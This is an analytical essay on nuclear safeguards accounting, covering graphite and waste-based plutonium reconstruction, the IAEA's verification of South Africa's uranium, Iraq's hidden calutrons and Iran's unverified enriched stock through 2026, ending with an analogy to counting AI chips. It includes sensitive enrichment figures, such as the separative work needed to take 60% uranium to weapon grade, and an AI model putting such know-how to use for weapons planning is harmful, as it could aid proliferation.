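R₀ is the natural ratio, R is the measured one, σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. If the ratio has fallen to 80% of its natural value at one place and to 64% at another, the second place has received twice as many neutrons, because 0.64 is 0.8 squared. Analysts don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because a block with twice as much would have the same starting ratio. They use a computer model of the reactor to convert the neutron count at each place into the amount of plutonium made in the nearby fuel, then add up the results for the whole core.

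Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (2004) explains that the method works without a detailed operating history, although a history reduces the uncertainty. The method is therefore useful if inspectors distrust the operator's records.

The American laboratory tested the method on Trawsfynydd Unit II, a commercial reactor in Wales that was beginning decommissioning. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that the team took 90 graphite samples and relied mainly on the titanium in them. The team estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium over its lifetime, with a standard error of 5.2%. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* confirms that the analysts did not know the operator's figure when they made their estimate. The two figures agreed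 within 0.3%.

The 5.2% error is a better guide to the method's accuracy than the 0.3% difference, because an estimate with a 5.2% error would fall within 0.3% of the true value only about one time in 20. On 3.63 tonnes, a 5.2% error is about 190 kg, or 24 significant quantities. The operator also supplied the reactor's design and fuel history, which a hostile government might withhold. Wood and colleagues estimate an error of 7% when analysts know very little about the reactor and use about 30 samples.

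The amount of plutonium left uncertain depends on the size of the programme as well as the percentage error. North Korea's reactor had probably made about 80 kg of plutonium by 2018, and 5.2% of that is about 4 kg, half a significant quantity. For Russia's 13 plutonium-producing reactors, Wood and colleagues calculate that independent errors of 5% each would partly cancel, leaving an error of 1.4% in the total. If the total was 125 tonnes, one of the published estimates, that error is about 1.7 tonnes, or more than 200 significant quantities. Wood and colleagues concede that the errors would not be fully independent, since a mistake in a shared reactor model would affect all 13 estimates.

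The graphite also cannot show when the reactor made the plutonium, how much of it a plant later separated, or where it went. Wood and colleagues put the uncertainty in reprocessing losses alone at 1 to 2% of production, and better graphite measurements would not reduce it. In some Russian reactors, operators replaced graphite parts, and accidents may have contaminated others. The method is still in development, and American and British teams took 48 more samples from Trawsfynydd's other reactor in 2022.

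### Reading the waste

Reprocessing waste can outlast the plant that produced it, and it contains many more isotopes than the few the IAEA measured in North Korea. Göttsche simulated a mixture of waste from a declared campaign 10 years ago and a secret one 30 years ago. Five isotopes were enough to recover the age and irradiation of both batches and their shares of the mixture. Using the state's accurate declaration of the later campaign reduced the uncertainty about the secret one by 30 to 50%.

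Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) applied this approach to the question left over from 1994 in *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*. They simulated a tank of mixed waste from the Yongbyon reactor under two histories up to 2018. In one, operators replaced the whole core in 1989, so the tank contained six batches. In the other, the first core stayed until 1994, so it contained five. The analysis used eight isotope ratios, each with an assumed error of 5%, and favoured the correct history in both cases.

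The method was less successful at estimating the amount of plutonium. Before using the simulated samples, Jung and colleagues estimated total production at 81 ± 3 kg. The samples changed this to 79 ± 2 kg for the five-batch history and 83 ± 3 kg for the six-batch one. These ranges overlap, and the second is no narrower than the starting estimate. The method also could not determine when each batch had left the reactor.

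It was better at exposing a false declaration. When the researchers gave it ranges for the fuel's irradiation that were all too high, the results clustered at the lower limit of each range. Inspectors who saw this would know that something was wrong and that the true values were lower, and could ask the state to explain.

All this work used simulated samples. It also assumed that all the waste was in one tank, but a state could store the waste from a secret campaign elsewhere, as North Korea may have done in its camouflaged buildings. Research on the method continues. At a German physics conference, *Nuclear archaeology with reprocessing waste* (Jung, 2026) presented the framework, and *Nuclear archaeology with normalizing flows* (Unruh and Göttsche, 2026) described a version based on machine learning.

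### Late evidence still requires access

Inspectors can challenge a false declaration about fissile material even decades later. In 1992, specks of plutonium contradicted North Korea's account of events two years earlier, even though its operators had cleaned the glove boxes. To remove all such evidence, a state would have to deal with the waste and the reactor as well as the plutonium, but it could instead keep inspectors away from them. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013), a study of continuously monitoring reactors through the particles they emit, notes that methods applied long after production yield nothing if a state ends access first, citing North Korea as its example.

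Access can also come too late for some evidence. Once someone moves a fuel rod without recording where it was, its original position is lost, however long its plutonium lasts. The evidence in the graphite and the waste is more robust. If they are still at Yongbyon, inspectors could use them to test what North Korea declared in 1992, but North Korea has not let inspectors in since 2009.

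## Did accounting establish absence in South Africa?

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. Six weeks later it sent the IAEA its initial report, which listed its nuclear plants and material, including hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that it had never declared before. The government did not mention that much of this uranium came from six nuclear bombs it had secretly built and then dismantled before the agreement took effect.

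In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. South Africa let inspectors see nearly everything, whereas North Korea soon afterwards refused them the places and samples they wanted. The South African case therefore shows what accounting can establish under favourable conditions.

### The plants and their records

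All the HEU came from the Pilot Enrichment Plant near Pretoria. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, the plant mixed uranium hexafluoride with hydrogen and spun the gas inside small fixed tubes to separate the isotopes. Operators first withdrew HEU in January 1978. In August 1979 the hydrogen reacted with the hexafluoride, and they withdrew no more HEU until July 1981. They spent half of 1986 making low-enriched uranium (LEU) and shut the plant in February 1990. The much larger Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant, which reached full operation in 1988, made only LEU, for the Koeberg nuclear power station.

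A team of senior safeguards staff began work in late 1991 and first reported in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). South Africa initially offered the pilot plant's operating records. The team considered these insufficient and also obtained accounting records for both enrichment plants, figures for imported material and data on the pilot plant's electricity use. Many of these records went back to the mid-1970s, although the safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years.

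The team calculated a uranium-235 balance for each enrichment plant. It also checked the pilot plant's logs of feed, product, electricity and working stages against one another, concentrating on periods when production had fluctuated. Inspectors followed the enriched uranium through the factories that turned it into metal and fuel, analysed many samples of enriched and depleted uranium, and visited every site they asked to see.

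This evidence had gaps. The electricity data began only in 1980, after the plant had made the HEU for the first bomb. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state company that ran the plants, had calculated material unaccounted for (MUF) every year, but mainly for its financial accounts. Its managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain equipment and measure the contents, so the team left these MUF figures out of its evaluation.

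Some of the natural uranium fed into the pilot plant before 1980 had come from abroad. South Africa also kept its foreign suppliers secret and withheld the shipping documents, so inspectors could not check that part of the feed against the suppliers' records.

### Why the tails mattered so much

Neither plant's uranium-235 balance closed. The IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" without giving their size and suggested that poor accounting might be the cause. Operators at the pilot plant had measured the enriched product well, but they had no formal programme for controlling measurements of the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, because managers thought it was worth little.

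Measuring the tails afterwards was difficult. Operators had usually filled each storage cylinder in five or six layers, and the share of uranium-235 in the tails had ranged from 0.2% to 0.6% over the plant's life. Nobody had mixed the layers, so a sample from one could misrepresent the whole cylinder. The number of cylinders is also unclear. Cochran gives about 600, while Stumpf (1995), speaking as head of the AEC, gave more than 270.

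Cochran puts the tails at 370,643 kg, with an average of 0.456% uranium-235. They therefore contained about 1,690 kg of uranium-235. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that all the HEU the plant ever made contained only 677 kg. Cochran also subtracts about 37,000 kg of tails that the plant produced while it was filling up and yielding no product, which leaves 333,644 kg. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the average assay, the measured share of uranium-235, changes the balance by

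333,644 kg × 0.0001 = 33 kg, or 370,643 kg × 0.0001 = 37 kg

Either amount is more than one significant quantity (25 kg).

The AEC's own estimate of the standard error was 0.071 percentage points, seven times as large. Over the full tonnage, that error amounts to 263 kg of uranium-235. By the 3.29σ rule, the balance could reliably detect only losses of about 865 kg or more, which exceeds the plant's entire HEU output. If all 677 kg had been missing, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still have missed the loss almost one time in five. If 25 kg had been missing, the same test would have had a 6% chance of raising an alarm.

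South African officials said that two standard deviations, or 526 kg, was over five times the actual discrepancy. (The abstract of Cochran's paper prints 256 kg, apparently by mistake.) From the officials' statement, Cochran infers a discrepancy of 88 to 105 kg of uranium-235, or about four significant quantities. The upper figure follows directly, but the lower one assumes that the officials would have said "over six times" if that were true. Cochran accepts that the discrepancy could have been smaller.

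If the tails averaged between 0.48% and 0.49% uranium-235, nothing was missing. The IAEA's explanation was plausible, since even 105 kg is less than half a standard deviation. But a state that had hidden 100 kg of uranium-235 could have had the same discrepancy. Cochran points out that a better measurement of the tails could just as easily have increased the discrepancy as reduced it.

To detect the loss of one significant quantity with 95% probability, inspectors would have needed to know the average assay to within about 0.002 percentage points, which is 35 times more precise than the AEC's estimate. That is about 0.4% of the value being measured, which is looser than the 0.2% to which the IAEA expects an enrichment plant to close its whole balance. A much better result was physically possible, but the way operators had filled, sampled and recorded the cylinders prevented it.

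### The weapons missing from the 1992 report

In September 1992 the team reported that it found "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material or its list of facilities was incomplete. The weapons programme was still secret, and the report did not mention it.

The bomb material was nonetheless in the inventory. Between March and September 1991 Armscor, the state arms company, melted down the HEU from the weapons and returned it to the AEC. The last of it arrived ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. Inspectors could weigh the metal and measure its enrichment, but neither measurement showed that it had once been in a bomb. Kelley (2023) confirms in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa had no duty to tell them. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who worked for the IAEA, later helped to investigate the programme.

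The list of facilities left out the weapons plant for a similar reason. Armscor had decontaminated its buildings before the agreement took effect, so they no longer held any material that South Africa had to declare.

On a tip, the inspectors had visited a military range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, but they were unable to confirm the programme. They saw a corrugated metal building there and were told that the air force used it as a store and workshop. They reported no evidence of nuclear testing at the site. The report was accurate, because South Africa had never carried out a nuclear test there, but the country had dug two shafts at the site for a test. Stumpf later said that workers had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987, and this was almost certainly the building the inspectors saw.

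At Pelindaba, the AEC's main research centre, they also visited Building 5000, which Western intelligence had told the IAEA about. The AEC described it as an abandoned facility for general reactor experiments. Scientists had in fact used it to test the first bomb's uranium by briefly bringing the uranium to the point of a chain reaction.

Some inspectors had already guessed the truth from the inventory. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former inspector recalls that the HEU was far more than South Africa's Safari research reactor could have needed. Much of it was also weapon-grade metal. IAEA rules on safeguards confidentiality kept the agency from making such suspicions public, but the press soon reported that the stockpile existed. In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid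 movement, charged that the government might have hidden some weapon-grade uranium from the IAEA.

The 1992 finding thus concerned how much material South Africa had and where it was. The finding was not evidence that the country had never built a bomb, and the IAEA did not claim that it was.

### Disclosure and the second investigation

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. According to Stumpf, the government had kept quiet in 1991 partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Two members of the IAEA team were at Pelindaba on the day of the announcement and visited the weapons facilities the next day.

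The new information gave inspectors another set of records to compare with the AEC's. Officials had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by 23 March, but records of how Armscor had dismantled the uranium parts survived in enough detail for inspectors to match them to the AEC's accounts. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that all the HEU supplied to the weapons programme had gone back to the AEC and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. Albright gives the programme's total as 478 kg, of which 385 kg was in the cores of the six bombs and an unfinished seventh. Another 88 kg had become scrap and been recycled, and about 6 kg had been lost.

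The audit could not establish the same for natural and depleted uranium. Neither organisation had recorded how much of it went into experimental devices, because both regarded it as ordinary metal.

Inspectors also rechecked the pilot plant's balance. They made four more visits and reviewed particular periods of operation and shutdown, which reduced the discrepancy substantially, though the IAEA did not say by how much. In its report, the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the HEU, LEU and tails were together consistent with the uranium fed into the plant.

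In a separate check, inspectors estimated how much HEU the plant could have produced, given its operating hours and performance. They examined many thousands of operating records and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture. They again found it reasonable to conclude that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration. This check was valuable because it did not rely on the tails assay, but it too was imprecise. If the plant's output was equivalent to about 750 kg of 90% enriched uranium, a 10% error would be 75 kg, nearly three significant quantities.

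These checks depended on the records being genuine. South Africa let inspectors take samples of the documents abroad, where the FBI and agencies in other countries dated them, and the results agreed. In the PNNL interviews, the inspector who reconstructed 15 years of operations says the operators' personal habits were so recognisable that he never suspected forgery.

The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes the 1993 result to adding previously unreported HEU from the weapons. This appears to be wrong, because the IAEA found the plant's possible output consistent with the initial report of 1991, and its audit found that the weapons HEU had been under safeguards from the beginning. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, said that nothing cast doubt on South Africa's statement that it had reported all the HEU. He explained in the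 IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister* that the agency had worded its findings carefully because of the "difficulty, indeed impossibility" of categorical statements in this area.

The discrepancy at the Semi-Commercial plant remained open in September 1993. The team had given it lower priority because that plant made only LEU.

### Cochran's estimate and the declared stock

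South Africa kept the size of its HEU stock confidential. Cochran estimated it from outside by calculating from the tails how much HEU the plant should have made, then subtracting the discrepancy. He got 735 ± 53 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Albright's later figures for the actual stock are in kilograms of HEU at an average enrichment of about 70%, so the two are best compared by uranium-235 content.

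| | Uranium-235 (kg) | Equivalent at 90% enrichment (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran: HEU output calculated from the tails | 758 | 843 |
| Cochran: the same, less the discrepancy | 662 | 735 |
| South Africa's 1991 figure for production (921 kg of HEU), as reported by Albright | 647 | 719 |
| Albright: total production, including later finds (993 kg of HEU) | 677 | 752 |
| Albright: stock remaining in 1991 (about 814 kg of HEU) | 566 | 629 |

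Cochran's estimate is close to the amount the plant produced, but it is 96 kg of uranium-235 above the amount still in stock, mainly because Cochran did not subtract HEU used in blending. By 1991 South Africa had mixed 169 kg of HEU, containing 111 kg of uranium-235, into fuel for its power reactors. Albright's stock figure also includes 38 kg of uranium-235 in fuel already sent to the Safari reactor, while Cochran's estimate excludes such fuel. Adjusting for both leaves a difference of about 23 kg of uranium-235, well within Cochran's stated error.

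This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cochran's stated error covers only his assumptions about which tails came from starting the plant up and from making reactor fuel. It leaves out the error in the tails assay, which he puts at 526 kg of uranium-235. South Africa also originally supplied both the tails figures and the statement about the discrepancy. His estimate therefore shows that South Africa's figures were roughly consistent with one another, but it could not have detected a well-constructed set of false figures.

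### From waste drums to the broader conclusion

The inventory kept changing after the favourable 1993 report. Filters, scrap and other waste containing small amounts of highly enriched uranium filled thousands of drums on a hill at Pelindaba. Inspectors wanted a random sample, which sometimes meant reaching the last drum in the last row on a hill full of cobras and pythons.

The third and fourth rows of the table differ by 72 kg of HEU, containing about 30 kg of uranium-235. Staff recovered, identified or remeasured this material after the plant closed, and the 1991 declaration had not included it. Albright does not suggest that anyone had hidden it. The declaration was apparently honest, but it was short by more than one significant quantity, and inspectors in 1992 had found no evidence of a shortfall.

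South Africa adopted an Additional Protocol in 2002, and the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion about the country for 2010, nearly two decades after the first inspections. According to Kelley, work on some of the HEU waste continued until 2012. According to Creamer Media's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says*, the country still held HEU in 2024, most of it left over from the weapons programme.

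### How much the finding owed to physics

Uranium-235 is conserved during enrichment and decays very slowly, so inspectors in the 1990s could still measure the highly enriched uranium and tails (depleted uranium) produced in the 1970s and compare them with the recorded feed. South Africa could melt its bombs into ingots, but unless it diluted the metal, it would still have a stock of weapon-grade uranium that inspectors could not explain by the needs of a small research reactor.

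Given how imprecisely the tails were measured, the material balance alone could not have ruled out several hidden bombs' worth of HEU. The surviving records narrowed that uncertainty, but they survived partly by luck. If South Africa had kept only the five years of records that the agreement required, they would have covered about a third of the months in which the pilot plant made HEU. Inspectors would have had little evidence besides the tails for the remaining months.

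South Africa's cooperation made the records usable. Three of the inspectors, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, wrote in the IAEA's journal that they needed access to closed plants and old archives, and inspectors also needed staff who could explain the entries. South Africa invited them to go, in Stumpf's words, "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason". But cooperation does not prove honesty. A government hiding 100 kg of HEU in an unknown tunnel could have opened the same archives and issued the same invitation, although doing so would have increased the risk that someone would reveal the tunnel.

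The change of government in 1994 provided a further check, independent of the accounting. The ANC, which had raised the possibility of hidden uranium, won the election that April and took control of the AEC and Armscor. It had strong reason to expose any secret stock left by its opponents, but none has come to light.

Accounting therefore made it unlikely that South Africa had hidden a large part of its HEU, but it could not rule out a hidden stock of one or two significant quantities. Confidence that no such stock existed depends mainly on the records, the access and the change of government. Outsiders can no longer examine much of the detailed evidence. Kelley reports that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and that staff shredded the ones that turned up in 2008.

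## When has nuclear accounting been unable to support a finding of absence?

South Africa opened its archives, and inspectors checked nearly all the material it had. Iraq's declarations before 1991 passed inspection but left out an enrichment programme. In Iran, inspectors kept good accounts of enriched uranium until June 2025, when they lost access to it.

### Iraq's declared fuel and its hidden plants

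Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Iraq's most sensitive declared material was fuel for the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The fuel contained tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from the Soviet Union and France. IAEA inspectors counted the fuel about twice a year. They accounted for all of it in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again after the Gulf War of early 1991.

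The inspectors also did not know that Iraqi scientists at the same site had been developing calutrons, which enrich uranium by using a magnet to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 ions follow a slightly tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them as inefficient and published much of the design. Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a second at Ash Sharqat. By the time the war stopped the work, Iraq's calutrons had made little more than a kilogram of enriched uranium, containing less than 100 g of uranium-235, far below the significant quantity of 25 kg. But Iraq had designed Tarmiya to make about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year.

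None of this left a gap in the declared accounts, because the uranium Iraq fed into the calutrons had never entered those accounts. A plant at Al Qaim had recovered more than 100 tonnes of uranium from phosphate ore. One significant quantity requires about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, so this was enough in principle for some 16, although calutrons waste much of their feed. Full accounting did not apply to Al Qaim's crude concentrate. It should have begun at the plant that purified the uranium at Al Jesira, near Mosul, but Iraq did not declare that plant.

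Iraq also misused declared facilities on a small scale. Scientists irradiated undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor at Tuwaitha and separated a few grams of plutonium in a laboratory there. Inspectors had a right of routine access only to agreed points in declared buildings, so they could not routinely inspect other buildings on the same site.

The programme was discovered because Iraq lost the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors go anywhere. A defector and American satellite photographs helped inspectors find the calutrons. In June the inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines' parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

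The declared fuel was also at risk. In 1995 Iraq disclosed that, after invading Kuwait, it had started a crash programme to extract HEU from the safeguarded fuel and build one bomb. The war interrupted the work before Iraq had extracted any. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but visits were about six months apart, so that might have been too late. Unlike the hidden calutrons, which Iraq had left out of its declaration, this fuel was correctly declared, and the weakness was in the timing of inspections.

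### How Iraq led to the Additional Protocol

The IAEA first tried to make better use of the powers it had. In February 1992 its Board affirmed that inspectors could demand special inspections at undeclared places. North Korea refused such an inspection a year later. The Board also asked states to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant. This rule, modified Code 3.1, replaced the 180-day rule, which still applied to Iran when it built Natanz.

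Other measures needed new legal authority. A review the agency began in 1993 led to the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. Much of it addresses what Iraq had been able to hide.

| What Iraq hid | What the Additional Protocol adds |
|---|---|
| Uranium recovered from phosphate | States report the location and output of uranium mines and concentration plants |
| The manufacture of calutrons | States report work on listed enrichment equipment, even if it involves no nuclear material |
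| Activities in other buildings at Tuwaitha | States describe every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors can visit at short notice, usually 24 hours |
| Purchases of equipment abroad | States report exports of listed nuclear equipment and confirm imports on request |
| Uranium processing at undeclared places | Inspectors can take environmental samples there |

A government willing to hide calutrons could also leave them out of its reports under the protocol. But it would have to make more false statements, which inspectors could check against suppliers' records, satellite photographs and swipe samples. Inspectors could also visit a suspicious place without requesting a special inspection, which in effect accuses the state of a violation. The protocol does not create a material balance for equipment, however. A state reports the scale of its centrifuge manufacturing, but inspectors do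 not account for every machine each year.

### Uranium at undeclared places in Iran

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021. In the second period, inspectors used the protocol to visit Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and a place the IAEA calls "Marivan" in 2020. The IAEA found particles of processed uranium at all three places, none of which Iran had declared. The IAEA also had questions about a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had extensively sanitised.

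In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of these places, and the agency delivered it on 31 May 2025. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, summarised the results in June in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. The agency had concluded that three undeclared locations, and possibly others, were part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible.

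Accounts differ on which three locations these were. Grossi listed Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where inspectors had found the particles. An archive's summary of *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's assessment, lists Lavisan-Shian instead of Marivan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) treats all four as part of the investigation. Iran disputed the assessment in an explanatory note, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and has suggested that saboteurs contaminated the sites. Inspectors could have tested that explanation more easily if Iran had not sanitised the sites.

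Grossi also said that the agency could not determine whether the related material "is still outside of safeguards". Uranium that Iran used in 2003 would still exist, since so little of it decays. It could be in a hidden store, in buried waste or mixed into Iran's declared stock. As with the plutonium samples from North Korea, the particles do not show how much there was. Conservation helps little here, because nobody outside Iran ever measured an opening stock. Iran's declared accounts could balance every year whether the missing uranium was a few grams or many kilograms.

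The Board responded on 12 June 2025 by finding Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

### The last figure for the 60% stock

The agency knew far more about Iran's declared enriched uranium. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

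Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency estimated the other 8 kg, partly from how the plants had been running. That 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The estimate is also consistent with the known rate of production: the stock had grown by 32.3 kg in the 27 days since the previous estimate, or about 36 kg a month, and the Fordow plant alone had been making more than 34 kg a month. Just before the attacks, the account of Iran's most sensitive declared material was therefore good enough that even a large error in the estimated part would not have hidden enough for a bomb.

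Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work at once, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all of them from Iran. On the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded plant. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

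By the end of July the agency had told Iran that verification of its HEU was overdue under the one-month detection goal. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), issued in February, records that Iran had by then allowed at least one visit to 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not affected. Iran had not allowed access to the bombed plants or reported on the material in them.

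The agency still had satellite photographs, which in February 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Such photographs cannot show whether the vehicles carried away any of the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and verification stopped once more. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the beginning of June, but not to any other site.

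The agency's report of 13 November 2026 described much the same situation. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi as writing that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Inspectors could not locate the 440.9 kg of HEU, which the agency had not verified for 17 months, or a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. They can no longer rule out that Iran diverted some of this material, though this does not show that it did.

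The same report raised the problem of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran had stopped following modified Code 3.1 in 2021, so in practice the agency had no right to the early design information that might have revealed this.

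Even if inspectors return, the bombing will have made the balance harder to close. Any uranium that leaked from broken cylinders is now contamination in rubble, where nobody can weigh it accurately. Iran could also report some of the stock as lost in the attacks when it had moved it elsewhere. A 10% allowance for such losses would be 44 kg of the 60% enriched material, slightly more than the 42 kg needed for one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium. Intact cylinders would be much easier to check, since inspectors could weigh them, measure the uranium's enrichment and compare the results with their records from before the attacks.

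### Two ledgers after 2021

Inspectors lost continuity of knowledge over centrifuges much earlier. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal that Iran made with six powers in 2015, they checked stored centrifuges and monitored the manufacture of rotors, the thin cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors. Iran stopped implementing its commitments under the deal in February 2021 and removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022.

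Inspectors kept their access to the declared enrichment plants, because the safeguards agreement required it. The two ledgers therefore developed differently.

| | Enriched uranium | Centrifuges, rotors and bellows |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2021 | Inspectors verified the total stock, including material still in the plants | Inspectors monitored manufacture and storage as well as installed machines |
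| February 2021 to June 2025 | Inspectors verified product once operators removed it from the process, and relied on Iran's estimates for a small share of the total | Inspectors saw the machines in declared enrichment plants, but not the workshops or stores |
| After 13 June 2025 | Inspectors had no access to the enrichment plants | Inspectors could no longer see the installed machines either |
| IAEA's view in September 2025 | The loss of continuity "urgently needs to be addressed" | The agency "will not be able to restore" continuity |

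The wording in the last row comes from the IAEA's September 2025 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. It suggests that the agency thought it could restore its account of Iran's uranium but not of the centrifuges, though it did not promise to restore either.

The IAEA had a much better account of Iran's uranium than of its centrifuges. Its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) records that inspectors had verified all the uranium enriched to 60% that Fordow had produced since November 2022. The agency knew that Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges at its three older enrichment plants, but it did not know how many more Iran had made since February 2021 and put somewhere else.

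A centrifuge ledger would need to be very accurate to reveal a small hidden plant. Some of Iran's cascades, the groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in steps, have 174 machines, less than 1% of the number installed in June 2025. If each machine did 4 separative work units (SWU) a year, the figure North Korea gave for its own, one such cascade could do about 700 SWU a year. Turning 42 kg of the 60% enriched uranium into a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes only 126 SWU, which the cascade could in principle do in about nine weeks.

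Until June 2025, inspectors' records of Iran's uranium partly made up for their lack of complete records of its centrifuges, because they had a good chance of noticing if Iran used its declared enriched uranium to feed a hidden cascade. Now they cannot locate that uranium or any spare centrifuges.

### Are machines harder to recover than material?

Centrifuges have properties that make their history hard to reconstruct. The two enrichment equations relate a plant's product to its feed and tails, but no similar equation gives the number of rotors a workshop must have made from a given amount of carbon fibre. Some rotors fail inspection, and others break in use. Operators can take machines apart and reuse the pieces, and a destroyed machine may leave only scrap. A rotor also contains nothing that dates its manufacture, as americium dates plutonium. AI chips are machines too, so counting them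 raises some of the same problems.

But the contrast between machines and material does not explain everything the IAEA lost track of in 2021. The agency said it would also be unable to restore continuity of knowledge over heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, and uranium ore concentrate. The uranium in concentrate is as well conserved and long-lived as the enriched uranium whose account survived. Inspectors lost track of it because for more than four years they could not monitor how much concentrate Iran produced or obtained, or how much went to the conversion plant. This gap also weakens the check on hidden centrifuges, since Iran could have fed them uranium from outside the enriched stock.

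Inspectors' legal rights of access mattered as much as the physical properties of what they were tracking. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to keep giving inspectors access to enriched uranium, while their access to centrifuge workshops and uranium ore concentrate depended on the JCPOA and the Additional Protocol. If inspectors had kept access to the workshops in 2021 but lost access to the enrichment plants, their records of centrifuges might have been better than their records of enriched uranium.

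Once inspectors return, nuclear material they had already measured will still be easier to account for than centrifuges. They have a verified stock to start from, and Iran would have to explain any difference by showing them uranium in another form or place, or by reporting losses they could investigate. Inspectors also have a starting count of centrifuges, from before February 2021, but they would have to add an unknown number made since. Production records, purchases of materials and interviews with staff could narrow the estimate, but Iran would supply most of this evidence, and measuring the surviving machines would not reveal whether others were missing. Material that inspectors never measured may be at least as hard to account for as centrifuges.

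Inspectors can still check the declared fuel at the Bushehr plant, and The Business Times reported two visits in the three months before the November 2026 report. The uranium from the Isfahan tunnels is just as well conserved and decays just as slowly, but the agency's latest figure for it is still the estimate for 13 June 2025. Uranium's properties make it possible to draw up a balance, but inspectors can use that balance to rule out a diversion only if they can reach the material and have an unbroken record to compare it with.

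## What would a material balance for AI chips look like?

Inspectors in Iran had a much better account of uranium than of centrifuges, so how well inspectors could count AI chips depends partly on which of the two a chip resembles. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) begins by comparing chips with uranium. It likens making chips to producing uranium concentrate, and training an AI model to enrichment. Training and enrichment both depend on an input that is hard to make and that governments could regulate.

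In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues correct their comparison of chips to uranium. The material that goes through training is data, and chips are the machines that process it. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than uranium, and a data centre, which houses many chips, is more like an enrichment plant.

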